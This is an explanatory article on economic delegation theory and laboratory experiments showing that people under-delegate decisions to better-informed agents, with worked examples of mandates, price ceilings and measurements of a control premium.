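# The intrinsic value of decision rights and under-delegation to better-informed agents

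## What it means to hand a decision to someone who knows more

The intrinsic value of a decision right is the value a person places on making a choice themselves, beyond whatever the choice earns them. Economists use the idea to explain under-delegation, the tendency of people to keep decisions that someone better informed would make more profitably for them. Under-delegation appears in laboratory experiments where participants give up earnings to stay in charge. It matters wherever one party can act for another, as with managers and their staff, clients and their brokers, or people and the software that negotiates for them.

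Someone has kept too much control if they would have done better by handing over more of it. Delegation theory, a branch of microeconomics that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s and 1980s, gives a way to calculate how much to hand over.

### A buyer and an agent

A buyer wants a second-hand van but has little idea what vans are selling for this month. She can haggle with the seller herself, or she can send an agent who follows the market every day. In the theory, the buyer is the principal, the person who holds the decision at the start and whose interests are at stake. The agent is the person or machine she may hand the decision to. If she sends the agent, she transfers a decision right, meaning the authority to settle the price and have the purchase go through at that price.

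She need not hand over the whole decision. Her instructions and limits, such as "pay no more than 14,000 euros", make up the agent's mandate. The mandate sets the agent's discretion, the range of prices the agent may accept without asking her. Firms give their own staff similar mandates. Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), in *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, studied industrial sales forces whose employers let them offer customers a discount up to a set maximum.

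The agent's interests differ slightly from the buyer's. An agent who earns a fee only when a deal closes would rather pay a bit extra than risk losing the van. The buyer also wants to avoid an offer so low that the seller goes to somebody else, but she prefers a lower price than the agent does. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, describe this trade-off in Holmström's model. To use what the agent knows, the principal has to grant discretion, but the agent can then use it to move the decision toward their own interests.

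### How much discretion to give

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates the version of the model that Holmström published in 1984, which fits the van well. The price that would be best for the buyer is θ (theta), measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 might stand for 5,000 euros and 1 for 15,000. The agent knows θ, but the buyer knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. If the van sells at price p, the buyer's loss is (p − θ)², so she loses little when the price is slightly above or below θ and a great deal when it is far off. The agent would most like to pay θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. At b = 0.1, the agent wants to pay 1,000 euros more than is best for the buyer. She cannot correct this with bonuses or fines, because the model leaves out payments between the two.

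If the buyer decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the scale, p = 1/2, and her expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives the agent full discretion, the agent always chooses θ + b, and she always loses b². Full discretion is therefore better when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. On the euro scale, she does better sending an agent who overpays by 2,800 euros than deciding alone.

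She can do better than either with a price ceiling. Under a ceiling c the agent pays θ + b as long as that is below c, and pays c otherwise. Her expected loss is then

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the low values of θ, where the ceiling makes no difference, and the second covers the rest. The loss changes with c at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With that ceiling, the loss is b² − 4b³/3 for any b up to 1/2. For b = 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9 (14,000 euros) and the loss is about 0.0087.

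At b = 0.1, the ceiling of 0.9 binds only when θ is above 0.8. If the buyer knew only that, she would guess 0.9, the midpoint between 0.8 and 1, so the ceiling belongs there. Ball and Gao's general condition is that the best ceiling equals the decision the principal would choose if she knew only that the ceiling binds. In the van case, the ceiling never leaves her worse off than full discretion would, because when it binds, 0.9 misses θ by at most 0.1, and the agent would have overshot by 0.1.

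Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a short argument that no mandate does better than a single price ceiling. Any set of permitted prices works as a menu, from which the agent picks the price closest to θ + b. Whenever the agent gets that price or a higher one, the buyer loses at least b². She can gain only by holding the price down when θ is high, and a single ceiling does this best. Once b reaches 1/2, the best rule is to ignore the agent and fix the price at 1/2.

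A cautious buyer who keeps the decision and asks the agent for advice gains little from it, because she knows the agent has a reason to exaggerate. By Jain and Roy's formulas, when b = 0.1 the agent can credibly tell her only whether θ is below or above 0.3. She then pays 0.15 or 0.65, and her expected loss is about 0.031, three times what it would be if she gave the agent full discretion. When b is 1/4 or more, she learns nothing by asking.

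| Agent's bias b | Buyer decides alone | Buyer asks for advice | Full discretion | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (ceiling 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (ceiling 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (ceiling 0.7) |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 (ceiling 0.6) |

In this example, full discretion beats advice whenever the advice carries any information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent's choice, though it looks like a harmless precaution, typically lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict is extreme.

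### When the agent still has to find out

So far the agent has known θ without effort. If the agent must work to learn θ, the mandate also affects how hard the agent works. Ball and Gao show that the best mandate may then rule out a band of intermediate prices as well as the high ones. The band surrounds the price an uninformed agent would choose, so excluding it gives the agent more reason to learn θ.

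In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A buyer who insists on approving every deal but knows nothing about vans has only formal authority. She signs whatever her agent brings her because she fears picking something worse herself.

In their model the principal and the agent each investigate a set of possible projects (different vans, say). The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by spending effort. The principal's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Before effort costs, she can expect

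EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps authority, and
eαB + (1 − e)EB if she delegates.

If both probabilities are fixed, the principal does better by Ee(1 − α)B when she keeps authority. The right to decide matters only when both parties are informed, because otherwise the uninformed one follows the other's suggestion. But delegation raises e, the agent's probability of being informed, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more to gain from learning. If B = 100, α = 0.8 and both probabilities are 0.5, the principal earns 70 by keeping authority and 65 by delegating. If delegation raises e to 0.7, she earns 71 by delegating, even if she searches just as hard as before.

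Under these formulas, the principal also has good reason to keep some decisions. When E is larger than α, her payoff falls as an agent who holds authority learns more. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep the activities they know very well from experience.

### Too little delegation and too much

The buyer's loss, (p − θ)², does not depend on who chose p. Payoffs in Aghion and Tirole's model don't depend on who decides either, so authority is worth having only because of the projects it leads to. The instrumental value of a decision right is what it is worth because of the outcomes it lets its holder bring about. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) observe that economic models of authority commonly treat decision rights as purely instrumental. They ask whether people also value these rights intrinsically, apart from their effect on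 outcomes. Someone who does may accept a lower expected payoff to decide for herself, and the amount she gives up is her control premium.

The purely instrumental model is still a useful benchmark. After counting all monetary and effort costs, a principal under-delegates if she keeps a decision when she would do better by letting the agent make it, and over-delegates if she hands over a decision when she would do better by keeping it. A buyer who haggles alone when b = 0.1 under-delegates, since she loses 0.083 and could have lost only 0.0087 by delegating. A buyer who gives full discretion to an agent with b = 0.4 over-delegates, since she loses 0.16, about twice what she would have lost by haggling alone.

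The clause about costs matters. If the agent charged a fee worth 0.08 on the same scale, and haggling took the buyer no time or trouble, her total loss from sending the agent would be almost 0.089, and she would be right to haggle herself. The right choice also depends on which mandates are available. At b = 0.3, she should haggle herself if the only alternative is full discretion, but send the agent if she can set a ceiling. She can also restrict the agent too much. At b = 0.1, a ceiling of 0.7 gives her a loss of about 0.015, which is worse than setting no ceiling.

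### Other reasons to keep a decision

Under-delegation is defined by payoffs, whatever the motive. The buyer who haggles alone at b = 0.1 may not care about control at all. Several other motives would lead her to the same choice, and an experimenter has to rule them out before treating the money she gives up as a control premium.

She may be overconfident. If she wrongly believes she can place θ within a band 0.2 wide, she expects to lose only about 0.003 by deciding alone, and the agent looks like a waste of money. Or she may distrust the agent more than the agent deserves. If she thinks the agent's bias is 0.4 when it is 0.1, she will refuse to grant full discretion, and given that belief she is right to refuse. She may also doubt that the agent will put in enough effort. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, considered whether principals keep authority because they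 expect a lazy agent, and checked this against what the principals in their experiment expected.

Risk aversion can make a person either more or less willing to delegate, so it does not by itself explain why people keep decisions. In the van example, a buyer who decides alone loses between 0 and 0.25, depending on θ, while one who gives the agent full discretion always loses b². A risk-averse buyer should therefore be more willing to send the agent. In another setting, the agent's choices might be riskier than her own, and risk aversion would then make her keep the decision. The experimenter therefore needs to know how risky each option is, as well as how risk-averse the participant is.

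Much the same goes for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds. A buyer may know how van prices vary but not how the agent will behave, which is a reason to keep the decision. The argument reverses if she does not know the odds in the market. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a principal who knows the agent's bias but not how likely each θ is, and therefore judges every mandate by its worst case. Her loss can be as high as 1/4 if she decides alone, but never exceeds b² under full discretion. Among mandates without randomisation, full discretion is therefore an optimal choice for every b up to 1/2, well above the 0.289 beyond which it does worse on average than deciding alone.

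Two more motives concern what happens after the deal. The buyer may fear learning that she would have struck a better bargain herself. Fehr and colleagues model this as regret aversion, in which people suffer from comparing what they got with what another choice would have brought. The buyer may also care what the agent earns. If she sends the agent, she pays a fee and accepts a price that suits the agent better. A buyer who resents that will keep the decision, while a generous one may delegate at her own expense.

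A principal's choice to keep or delegate a decision reflects her beliefs about what the agent will do and her attitudes to risk, ambiguity and the other party's payoff. As Bartling and colleagues point out, an experimenter who sees only the choice does not observe these beliefs and attitudes.

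## Experiments in which people keep control and earn less

Three experiments published between 2013 and 2017 recorded participants' beliefs as well as their choices. In all three, people often kept a decision even when their own beliefs implied they would earn more by handing it over. To separate a wish for control from overconfidence, the experimenters either used a task that didn't depend on ability or asked participants to rate their own ability.

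### The authority-delegation game

Fehr and colleagues turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. A principal and an agent face 36 cards, one of which will determine what both of them earn. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. The other 35 lie face down in random order. One of these is red and pays the principal 40 points, one is blue and pays the agent 40, and the remaining 33 are white and pay nothing. Each party also earns either 20 or 35 points if the other's 40-point card is chosen. A face-down card picked at random has an expected value of little more than 2 points at best, so an uninformed player does better with the face-up card.

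A round has six steps.

1. The principal starts with the right to choose the card. She either keeps it or gives it to the agent for the rest of the round.
2. Both parties privately decide how hard to search, on a scale from 0 to 100. The number is the percentage chance of learning where every card lies. Searching at level E costs 25(E/100)² points, so level 20 costs 1 point, level 50 costs 6.25 and certainty costs 25.
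3. Both state how hard they expect the other to search, with and without the decision right.
4. Each party privately learns either the position of every card or nothing.
5. The party without the decision right (the subordinate) recommends a card. The other party sees which card it is, but not what it pays unless their own search has succeeded.
6. The party with the decision right (the controlling party) picks a card.

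Players used the decision right much as the model assumes. Principals who kept control and knew the cards picked red every time, and agents who had control and knew the cards picked blue in 97 percent of cases. Players in control whose search had failed followed the subordinate's recommendation about 95 percent of the time. A principal who delegates therefore almost always gets the blue card when the agent's search succeeds, and can expect red only when the agent's search fails and her own succeeds.

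Whether she earns more by delegating depends mostly on how much the blue card is worth to her. Suppose it pays her 35 points, while the red card pays the agent only 20. If she keeps authority, she searches at 45 and the agent at 35 in the model's equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing only their own search level. She then gets red with probability 0.45, blue with probability 0.19 and the face-up card otherwise, and earns 23.3 points on average after search costs. If she delegates, she searches at 25 and the agent at 55. Her chance of red drops to 0.11, but her chance of blue rises to 0.55 and she spends less on searching, so she earns 25.6 points on average.

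Including several control treatments, 504 people took part, mostly students in Zurich. In the four main treatments, each principal played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen agent. These four treatments differed only in what each party earned from the other's favourite card.

| Treatment | Principal's points from blue | Agent's points from red | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings, authority kept | Principal's average earnings, authority delegated |
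|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOW | 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| LOW | 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| HIGH | 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| PHIGH | 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Ordinary error explains some of the gap between the predictions and the results. In PLOW and LOW, where principals should never have delegated, they did so about 15 percent of the time. They were apparently trying it out, since two thirds of those who delegated in one round kept authority in the next. If principals had made errors at the same rate in HIGH and PHIGH, where they should always have delegated, they would have delegated around 85 percent of the time. The actual rates were about half of that or less. In PHIGH, 40 percent of principals never delegated at all.

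In equilibrium, a principal in HIGH gains only 0.7 points by delegating, so even a small dislike of giving up authority would be enough to overturn the prediction that 100 percent delegate. In practice, delegating earned principals nearly 6 points more than keeping control in HIGH, and more than 8 points more in PHIGH.

### Why principals did not delegate

Overconfidence can explain little in this game, because the search level is the probability of success and the principal has no skill to overrate. She could still be too pessimistic about the agent, which is why the design includes step 3. For each decision to keep authority, Fehr and colleagues calculated what the principal could have expected from delegating, given her own guess about the agent's effort. Delegating and then searching at the best level for a subordinate would have raised her expected earnings in 68 percent of these cases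 in HIGH and 92 percent in PHIGH. This comparison somewhat favours delegation, because it assumes ideal behaviour after delegating but uses the principal's actual behaviour when she kept authority. But even if she had stopped searching altogether after delegating, delegation would have been better in 47 percent of cases in HIGH and 75 percent in PHIGH. A remaining weakness is that participants earned nothing for stating their beliefs accurately.

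Risk aversion doesn't explain why principals keep authority either, at least in PHIGH, where a cautious principal should have preferred to delegate. At the average search levels there, a rough calculation gives a principal who keeps authority a 35 percent chance of ending up with only the face-up card, compared with 28 percent for one who delegates. She also spends more than 8 points on searching if she keeps authority, compared with about 1 point if she delegates.

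Ten rounds may have been too few to learn this, so Fehr and colleagues ran a 50-round version with 32 principals and a larger equilibrium gain from delegating, 17 percent. Delegation rose during the first half and then levelled off, averaging 56.5 percent over the last 25 rounds. More practice would probably not have changed much, because by then most principals consistently made the same choice. The half who mostly kept authority delegated in 11 percent of rounds, and those who mostly delegated kept authority in 12.5 percent.

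### Too much effort at the top and too little below

Authority also changed how hard people worked. Controlling parties searched more than they should have, given what they expected of the other party. Principals who kept authority in PHIGH searched at 58 on average when 46 would have been best, and agents who received authority in HIGH searched at 59 instead of 45. Subordinates often gave up, choosing a search level of zero between 28 and 54 percent of the time, depending on the role and treatment. Moving from 0 to 5 costs only 0.06 points, so zero makes sense only for someone who is practically certain that the other party will find the cards. A smaller group of subordinates searched too much, which kept the average close to what their beliefs justified.

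Principals gave up more earnings by keeping authority than the model predicts, because agents without authority put in little effort. In PHIGH, these agents chose an average search effort of 17, about half the predicted 35, and principals who kept authority earned 18.4 points instead of the predicted 23.3. Agents also earned less without authority, 15.9 points compared with 18.1 when they had it.

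Fehr and colleagues tested whether agents were punishing principals who had not trusted them by running a version of HIGH in which a computer tossed a virtual coin to decide who held authority. Agents searched about as hard as before in either role, so resentment or gratitude towards the principal is unlikely to explain their effort.

### Regret and ambiguity

Fehr and colleagues' own explanation is regret. Suppose a principal delegates in HIGH, searches anyway and finds the cards, but the agent has found them too and picks blue. She gets 35 points and knows that red would have given her 40. Because principals searched harder when they kept authority, she can tell that she would also have found the cards if she hadn't delegated, and could have picked red. If her own search had failed, she would have received the same 35 points without knowing where the red card was.

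These two outcomes paid the same, so someone who cares only about points should react to them in the same way. Yet principals were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate again after agents had overruled them than after getting the blue card in ignorance. In a questionnaire after the 50-round sessions, they rated the outcome in ignorance at 5.97 on a seven-point scale and being overruled at 4.59. Regret would also explain the search levels of zero, since a subordinate who does not look cannot find out what she is missing.

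Another treatment made overruling impossible by barring subordinates from searching or recommending anything. Principals delegated in 67.1 percent of rounds in this treatment, compared with 41.3 percent in a treatment that allowed overruling and had a similar equilibrium gain from delegating. The difference is large, but one treatment had only 14 principals and the other only 16.

This comparison also bears on ambiguity aversion, which Fehr and colleagues do not discuss. A principal who keeps authority largely determines her own odds by choosing how much to search, while one who delegates depends on an agent whose effort she can only guess. This difference is larger in the treatment that bars subordinates from searching, because a principal who keeps authority then knows her odds exactly and one who delegates relies entirely on the agent. If ambiguity were the main obstacle, delegation should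 have fallen in that treatment, but it rose.

Ambiguity may still be a reason for the remaining third of decisions, in which principals kept authority although nobody could have overruled them. Fehr and colleagues suspected that some people prefer to be in charge, and Bartling and colleagues later designed an experiment that excludes both regret and ambiguity. The evidence for regret as a personal trait is weaker than the evidence on overruling. Participants could accept or reject six gambles, each with an even chance of winning 6 Swiss francs or losing between 2 and 7. In HIGH and PHIGH, principals were 12 percent less likely to delegate for each gamble they turned down. But people may also turn down such gambles because they dislike losses or risk.

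### Betting on one's own answer

In the card game, keeping control also means having power over another person's earnings. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed that power in *The Control Premium*. Their participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Because ability matters in a quiz, overconfidence is a serious alternative explanation for betting on oneself, so the experimenters had to measure it.

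In the working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report recruiting 108 participants at the University of Delaware, of whom 86 took part in the three main conditions. Each participant previewed ten logic questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, with 15 seconds for each, too little time to solve most of them. After each preview she stated the probability that she, or her partner, would later answer correctly. She learned about the bets only after stating these probabilities. She then made ten choices between $20 if she got a particular question right and $20 if her partner got a particular question right. For each choice, the screen showed the two probabilities she had stated but not the questions. Since both bets paid either $20 or nothing, even a very risk-averse participant should have taken the one she thought more likely to pay.

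Suppose she has stated 55 percent for her own question and 65 percent for her partner's, and bets on herself. By her own estimates, she gives up a bet worth $13 for one worth $11. Now suppose she is overconfident and her true chance is 40 percent, while she is right about her partner. Her bet is worth only $8, so she loses $5 by not betting on her partner. Overconfidence explains $3 of that loss, the difference between the $11 she thinks her bet is worth and the $8 it is worth. It cannot explain the other $2, because even by her inflated estimate her bet is worth $2 less than a bet on her partner. Without the stated probabilities, an observer might attribute the whole $5 to overconfidence.

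In the published paper, participants bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of decisions, compared with 56.4 percent if they had maximised expected money given their beliefs. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

The gap is smaller in the working paper, where participants in the main conditions bet on themselves in 59.9 percent of decisions, against 56.3 percent if they had followed their stated probabilities. Accurate beliefs would have led to 50 percent, so overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess and the wish for control about one third. A separate group of 22 people, who saw the questions but never stated any probabilities, bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of decisions. Owens and colleagues think the other participants did so less often because their probabilities were on the screen, and betting on themselves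 then meant openly contradicting their own estimates. The size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on whether people can see what keeping control costs them.

Participants also bet on themselves less often when doing so cost them more. When the two probabilities were within 10 percentage points, they bet on themselves in 65.8 percent of decisions, 12 points more than their beliefs implied. When the difference exceeded 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. Most people behaved as if they had a personal limit, betting on themselves unless the partner's chance exceeded their own by more than that limit. The 8 to 15 percent range comes from two ways of estimating these limits. If everyone who never made a losing bet is counted as having a limit of zero, the average premium is $0.62, or 8 percent of average earnings. If each person's limit is assumed to lie midway between the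 closest choices that bracket it, the average is $1.19, or 15 percent.

Participants varied widely around the average. Under the stricter method, 45 of the 69 participants with a consistent limit were unwilling to pay anything for control, 18 were willing to pay, and 6 would have paid to have their earnings depend on the partner. The 18 who valued control were willing to give up about $3 on a $20 bet, and this minority of the students accounted for most of the measured premium.

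### What stated beliefs can miss

Owens and colleagues used a lottery procedure to encourage participants to state honestly how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The computer drew a random percentage. If it was higher than the participant's stated chance, she got a lottery with the drawn percentage as her chance of winning $20. If it was lower, she won $20 only for a correct answer. A participant who cares only about money does best by stating her true belief, but one who enjoys betting on herself has a reason to state a higher number, because that makes her pay more likely to depend on her own answer. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters: Controlling for Control* gives the example of a person who thinks she has a 60 percent chance of finishing in the top half at some task, but would rather bet on that than take a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning.

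If people overstate their confidence, the control premium would look smaller than it is. A person who states 65 percent when she believes 55 seems to be following her beliefs when she bets on herself, so she is counted as overconfident. Owens and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound. They also point out that researchers who infer overconfidence from people's willingness to bet on themselves will overestimate it, because some of those people merely like to be in control.

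Ambiguity is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a participant knows more about her own reasoning than about her partner's and may avoid the partner's bet for that reason. In one of the three main conditions, she saw how confident the partner was about the question. In another, she also saw the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly before. The gap between actual and money-maximising choices was 4.4 percentage points in the condition with no extra information and 0.4 in the condition with the most. Owens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ambiguity matters little, because the average personal limit rose from condition to condition and a few participants who kept betting on their partners at a loss had pulled the overall gap down. With only 20 to 29 usable participants in each condition, the two measures can easily conflict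 by chance, so the experiment doesn't settle how much ambiguity matters.

### Advisers with known success rates

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) recruited 54 people in London and analysed data from the 50 who finished. In the first part, participants chose between two unfamiliar shapes 120 times and tried to work out which kinds of shape won. No rule existed, and the program made each participant right exactly half the time. In one block, a correct choice won £10 and a wrong one won nothing, while in the other, a correct choice lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10.

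The second part offered an adviser for each of another 120 pairs. Participants knew the advisers were computer algorithms and saw each one's success rate and fee. With a £10 prize, delegating to an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time and charges £2 earns £7 on average, while choosing alone earns £5. If the same adviser charges £5, delegating earns £4, which is less than choosing alone. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues set the offers so that delegating was the better option exactly half the time.

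Participants delegated in 29 percent of trials. When delegation would have paid, they kept the choice 47 percent of the time with gains at stake and 48 percent with losses. When it would not have paid, they delegated only 5 percent of the time. In the gain block they earned on average £0.71 less per trial than they could have, and in the loss block they lost £0.68 more than necessary. The results for gains and losses were nearly identical, even though people might be expected to hand over a choice between bad outcomes to avoid blaming themselves.

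The control premium was larger than these averages because it measures how good an adviser had to be before the typical participant would delegate half the time. In the gain block, that adviser had to be worth £8.15, or £3.15 more than choosing alone. Overconfidence explained part of the premium, as participants still thought they were right 57 percent of the time after 120 trials of evidence. Taking each person's own estimate into account lowered the premium from £3.15 to £2.50 for gains and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses. The premium varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of £3.18 for gains and £6.81 for losses.

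Differences in confidence between pairs can explain only a little of the failure to delegate. Participants saw each pair before deciding whether to delegate, so they might have kept just the pairs they felt sure about, and a single estimate at the end of the experiment might not show this. But if a participant felt 90 percent sure of some pairs and 50 percent sure of the rest, an average of 57 percent means that she felt sure about roughly one pair in six. Even with self-estimates taken into account, participants failed to delegate in more than 40 percent of the trials in which they should have.

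Regret over particular choices is also a less likely explanation here than in the card game, because participants received no feedback in the second part and so never learned that an adviser had chosen badly or that they would have chosen better. A separate gambling task measured attitudes to risk and loss, and neither predicted who delegated. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues don't rule out ambiguity as a contributor, although they displayed the adviser's odds and left participants to judge their own. Participants may also have disliked algorithms in particular, which this design can't distinguish from a wish to choose for themselves.

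Participants also estimated how often they had made the right decision about whether to delegate. They had done so in roughly three quarters of trials, and their average estimate did not differ significantly from the actual rate. Participants who delegated better also tended to rate themselves higher, with a correlation of 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew their choices were suboptimal and kept control anyway. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because a participant may know that she got about a quarter of her decisions wrong without knowing that nearly all of those were choices she should have delegated. The result is still evidence against the idea that participants thought they were maximising their earnings, but it doesn't show whether they were making a mistake.

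### How well the results hold up

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, reran the card game with 202 participants in Fribourg to measure how hard agents work when the principal keeps authority. With the HIGH payoffs, agents' average search effort was 37, compared with 26 in the Zurich data. With the PHIGH payoffs, it was 34, compared with 17. Agents in Fribourg searched 11 to 14 points more than their own beliefs justified, so the low effort of subordinates did not reappear.

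A principal who keeps authority loses less when the agent searches harder. If the PHIGH agents in Zurich had searched at 34 instead of 17, a principal who kept authority and searched at 58 would have earned almost 2 points more per round, about a quarter of the earnings gap between principals who kept authority and those who delegated. Herz and Zihlmann analysed only the agents' effort, not the principals' decisions, so their results don't show whether principals in Fribourg were as reluctant to delegate as those in Zurich.

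Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, reran 18 experiments from two leading economics journals, including *The Lure of Authority*. Eleven of the 18 reruns produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects were on average about two thirds of their original size. They tested one difference between treatments from each paper, so their rerun of the card game did not test its best-known result, the gap between predicted and actual delegation.

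The London experiment comes closest to replicating the quiz, since in both a participant compares her own chance of success with someone or something else's. Both found a premium on control that overconfidence does not explain, but its size differed greatly. The average quiz participant gave up 3 to 6 percentage points of a chance at $20, while the London premium for gains was equivalent to 25 percentage points of a chance at £10.

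The payment rules may account for some of this difference. Participants in London received the average of ten random trials out of 120, so giving up £2.50 on one trial reduced their expected pay by about 2 pence. In most of the quiz sessions, participants had a one-in-three chance of being paid for their bets, and then for only one bet in ten, so a premium of $0.62 to $1.19 reduced their expected pay by 2 to 4 cents. If people value each decision at a few pence, the premium will look larger when each decision has less effect on their expected pay. This objection applies less to the card game, because Fehr and colleagues paid for every round of their main treatments.

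## Measuring what a decision right is worth in itself

In the card game, the quiz and the London experiment, the evidence for a wish for control was the part of participants' choices that their own beliefs could not explain. But that part also includes the effects of anything the experimenters measured badly or did not measure. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) raise this objection to treating it as a preference in *Choosing (not) to choose*.

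Two designs separate the value of deciding from the value of outcomes by starting at a point where someone who cared only about outcomes would be indifferent between delegating and deciding. If a participant still prefers to decide, outcomes can't be the reason. Bartling and colleagues inferred this point from participants' own choices, while Freundt and colleagues constructed it for each participant from two equally attractive lotteries.

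### The lowest effort a principal will accept

In the game Bartling and colleagues designed, a principal and an agent have a project with two versions. One version usually pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. Whoever holds the decision right picks the version and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In the simplest games, effort e costs 0.01e² points, and only the party with the decision right pays for it. If the project fails, each party gets 100 points, minus any effort cost.

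In game 1, the principal's version pays her 220 points if it succeeds and pays the agent 190. The agent's version reverses these amounts. Suppose the principal cares only about her expected points. If she keeps the decision right and works at e, she expects

100 + 1.2e − 0.01e².

If she keeps the decision right, her expected payoff is highest at e = 60, where she has a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, or 136 on average. If she delegates, she pays nothing for effort but gets the agent's version of the project. Her expected payoff is then 100 + 0.9e, where e is now the agent's effort, so it equals 136 when e = 40. She should therefore delegate if the agent's effort is at least 40 and keep the decision right otherwise.

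The experimenters asked principals for the lowest agent effort at which they would delegate, rather than whether they wanted to delegate. The agent first commits to an effort level. Without seeing it, the principal states a minimum between 1 and 100 and chooses her own effort and version in case she keeps the right. If the agent's effort is at least as high as her minimum, the agent gets the decision right. Otherwise, her own choices take effect.

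Suppose that holding the right is worth 9 points to the principal, regardless of the outcome. Keeping it is then worth 145 points to her, and she will give it up only for a gamble worth at least that much. She therefore demands an effort of 50, because 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145. Her own effort stays at 60, since the extra 9 points don't depend on how hard she works.

She loses points only if the agent's effort lies between 40 and 49, so she does not lose 9 points each time she plays. If the agent has chosen 30 or 70, a demand of 50 leads to the same result as a demand of 40. If the agent has chosen 45, she keeps the decision right and earns 136 points, whereas delegating would have earned her 140.5. She under-delegates only to agents who would earn her slightly more than she can earn herself.

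### Why ambiguity about the agent does not matter

A principal who is indifferent between keeping the right and delegating it when the agent's effort is 40 does best by stating 40 as her minimum, whatever she thinks the agent will do, because she then gets the gamble she prefers at every level of effort. If she states 50, she may keep the right when she would rather have delegated. If she states 30, an agent who chooses 35 will get the right, and she will expect 131.5 points instead of the 136 she would expect from keeping it. The agent doesn't see her number before choosing, so she cannot use it to make the agent work harder.

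For the same reason, ambiguity aversion cannot push her demand up. She doesn't know how hard the agent will work, but at each possible effort level she compares two gambles with known odds, and her demand is the level at which she switches from one to the other. Even a principal who plans for the laziest possible agent loses nothing by demanding 40, because she keeps the decision right if the agent's effort is lower than that.

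The principal has to guess which version of the project the agent will pick. The guess is easy, since participants picked the version that paid them more in 97.8 percent of cases. If a principal hoped that the agent would pick the version that paid her more, she would accept less effort from the agent, and the decision right would look less valuable than it is.

The design also leaves little room for the regret that Fehr and colleagues found in the card game. The party without the decision right doesn't search, so a principal who delegates cannot discover something that the agent then overrules. Participants also didn't learn their results until the end of the experiment.

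### Pricing the same gambles without the right

The break-even level of 40 in game 1 holds only for a principal who cares just about expected points. A principal who is risk-averse or resents the agent's earnings will be indifferent at some other level, so a demand of 50 does not yet prove that the principal values the decision right in itself.

Bartling and colleagues dealt with this by having each principal, in a later part of the experiment, put a price on the gambles she had created. Her choices in each game define two gambles. She faces the control gamble if she keeps the decision right, and the delegation gamble if she delegates and the agent works exactly as hard as she demanded and picks the agent's own favourite version. For a principal who works at 60 and demands 50 in game 1, the control gamble pays 184 points with probability 0.6 and 64 otherwise, while the delegation gamble pays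 190 or 100 with equal probability. Each gamble also pays another participant what the agent would have earned.

The principal saw the 20 gambles from the ten games in random order. For each one, she stated her certainty equivalent, the sure payment she found as good as the gamble. The experimenters did not mention projects or delegation in the instructions for this part, and they did not tell her that the gambles came from her own earlier choices.

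The computer drew a sure payment at random between the gamble's two possible payoffs. If the payment was at least as high as the principal's stated price, she received it, and otherwise she played the gamble. This encouraged honest prices because a principal who overstated her price might have to play the gamble when she would have preferred the payment, and one who understated it might have to accept the payment when she would have preferred the gamble.

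The intrinsic value of the decision right is then

certainty equivalent of the delegation gamble − certainty equivalent of the control gamble.

The intrinsic value of a decision right can be expressed as a percentage of the control gamble's certainty equivalent. In the example, the principal's certainty equivalent is 145 points for the delegation gamble and 136 for the control gamble, so the right is worth 9 points, or 6.6 percent. This difference doesn't show whether she likes deciding or dislikes having someone else decide for her.

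If she does not care about the right itself, the two prices should be equal, whatever her attitude to risk. A standard way to model risk aversion is to assume that a principal's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her earnings. In game 1, such a principal would choose an effort of about 53 and demand only about 30 from the agent, because delegating guarantees her 100 points, while she would be left with 72 if she kept control and failed. Her delegation gamble has an expected value of 127 points and her control gamble one of 135.5. Expected values alone would therefore suggest that she would pay to get rid of the right. But she would price both gambles at about 121 points, so the method would correctly give an intrinsic value of zero.

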